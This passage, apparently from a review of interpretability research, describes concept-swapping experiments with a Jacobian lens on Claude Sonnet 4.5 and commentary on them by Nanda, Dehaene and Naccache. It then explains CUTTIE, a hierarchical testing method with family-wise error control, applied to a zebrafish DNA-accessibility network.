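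The "ant" vector might contain some of the answer 6, which is the forwarding problem that He and Wu describe. Two results count against this. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Exchanging "France" for "China" could also change the capital, the language or the continent, depending on the prompt. Across 16 such relations, the exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. A vector could still contain a little of each answer, so the difference in depth is probably the stronger evidence.

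Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors without the lens, from average activations, and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but had most of the effect:

| What they exchanged | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

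Measures that weight directions by variance, such as matrix-based entropy and CKA, could easily miss a part this small.

In the same model, information was readable even during tasks that didn't use it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, one of them in Spanish, and the lens showed the name of the language whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer when they asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into it. The model must have used other information about the language for those two tasks.

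Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero with the strongest version of the removal, while accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because the text then contained the intermediate results.

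In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, written at Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. Experiments on translation and typing errors worked, but those on arithmetic and rhyme planning failed, possibly because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

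Nanda suggests that some of these facts don't need two steps. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capitals, the model can add the two at once. He thinks this is unlikely for Claude because of the difference in depth, and he finds the evidence for a store of intermediate concepts convincing. He also warns that errors in the lens vectors matter more for interventions than for reading, and that single tokens can't name every concept.

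The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many similarities but also important differences, including that recurrent activity sustains the contents of the workspace in the brain but is largely absent from a transformer's single pass through its layers. They also asked for evidence that content enters the workspace all at once, as it does in people. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the embeddings of two country names and found that, from about 38% of the way through the layers, the model's vectors switched sharply to one country or the other.

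It is less clear how far the findings apply to other models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated eleven families of experiments on Qwen and on two models that pass their vectors through the same layers several times. The three models succeeded on different families of experiments, and the differences corresponded to how the models had been trained rather than to their size.

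### Testing groups of units with error control

A search through hundreds of units will find some that seem important only by chance. If none of 352 units were related to a response, testing each at the 5% level would still select about 18. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false selection.

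The method, CUTTIE, first arranges a layer's units in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. It then tests the whole layer and moves down to smaller clusters only where the larger one passes. For a cluster of |C| units in a layer of M, it multiplies the p-value by M/|C|. With 64 units and an overall level of 5%, the unadjusted p-value must be at most 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a cluster of 16 and about 0.0008 for a single unit.

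Each test checks whether a cluster has information about the response that the rest of the layer lacks. CUTTIE predicts both the response and the cluster's values from the other units, then tests whether the two prediction errors are correlated. If two units are redundant copies, neither adds information to the other, but the pair can still pass the test as a cluster.

Researchers can apply the test to activations or to relevance scores, which divide the network's output among its units according to how much each contributed. A simulation with 32 units compared the two:

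| Units | Informative about the response | Used by the network | Found with activations | Found with relevance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 17–24 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25–32 | No | No | No | No |

With 2,000 or more examples, CUTTIE found nearly all the right clusters, and its error rate stayed close to 5%. The units with the highest average scores included a wrong one in almost every run. But in another simulation, relevance scores also selected uninformative units that the network used, because their patterns tended to occur alongside informative patterns that it didn't use.

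TCAV includes a comparison with random photographs, which the paper overlooks when it says that TCAV offers no statement of statistical confidence. However, this comparison doesn't control the error in a search through many groups of units.

CUTTIE's main application was to a convolutional network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 cell types. Proteins that regulate genes can reach accessible DNA, where they recognise short patterns called motifs. CUTTIE used relevance scores on 18,000 stretches of 512 letters to select 112 of 352 units in five layers, with a family-wise error rate of at most 2.5%. Although the network received no information about motifs during training, some first-layer units matched motifs of proteins with known roles in the corresponding cell types, such as GATA2 in endoderm and TP73 in epidermal cells.

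The error guarantee covers the choice of units, provided the predictions inside each test are accurate enough, but it doesn't cover the matching of units to motifs. Selecting a unit also doesn't prove that its motif makes the DNA accessible, because another property of the same region could be responsible.
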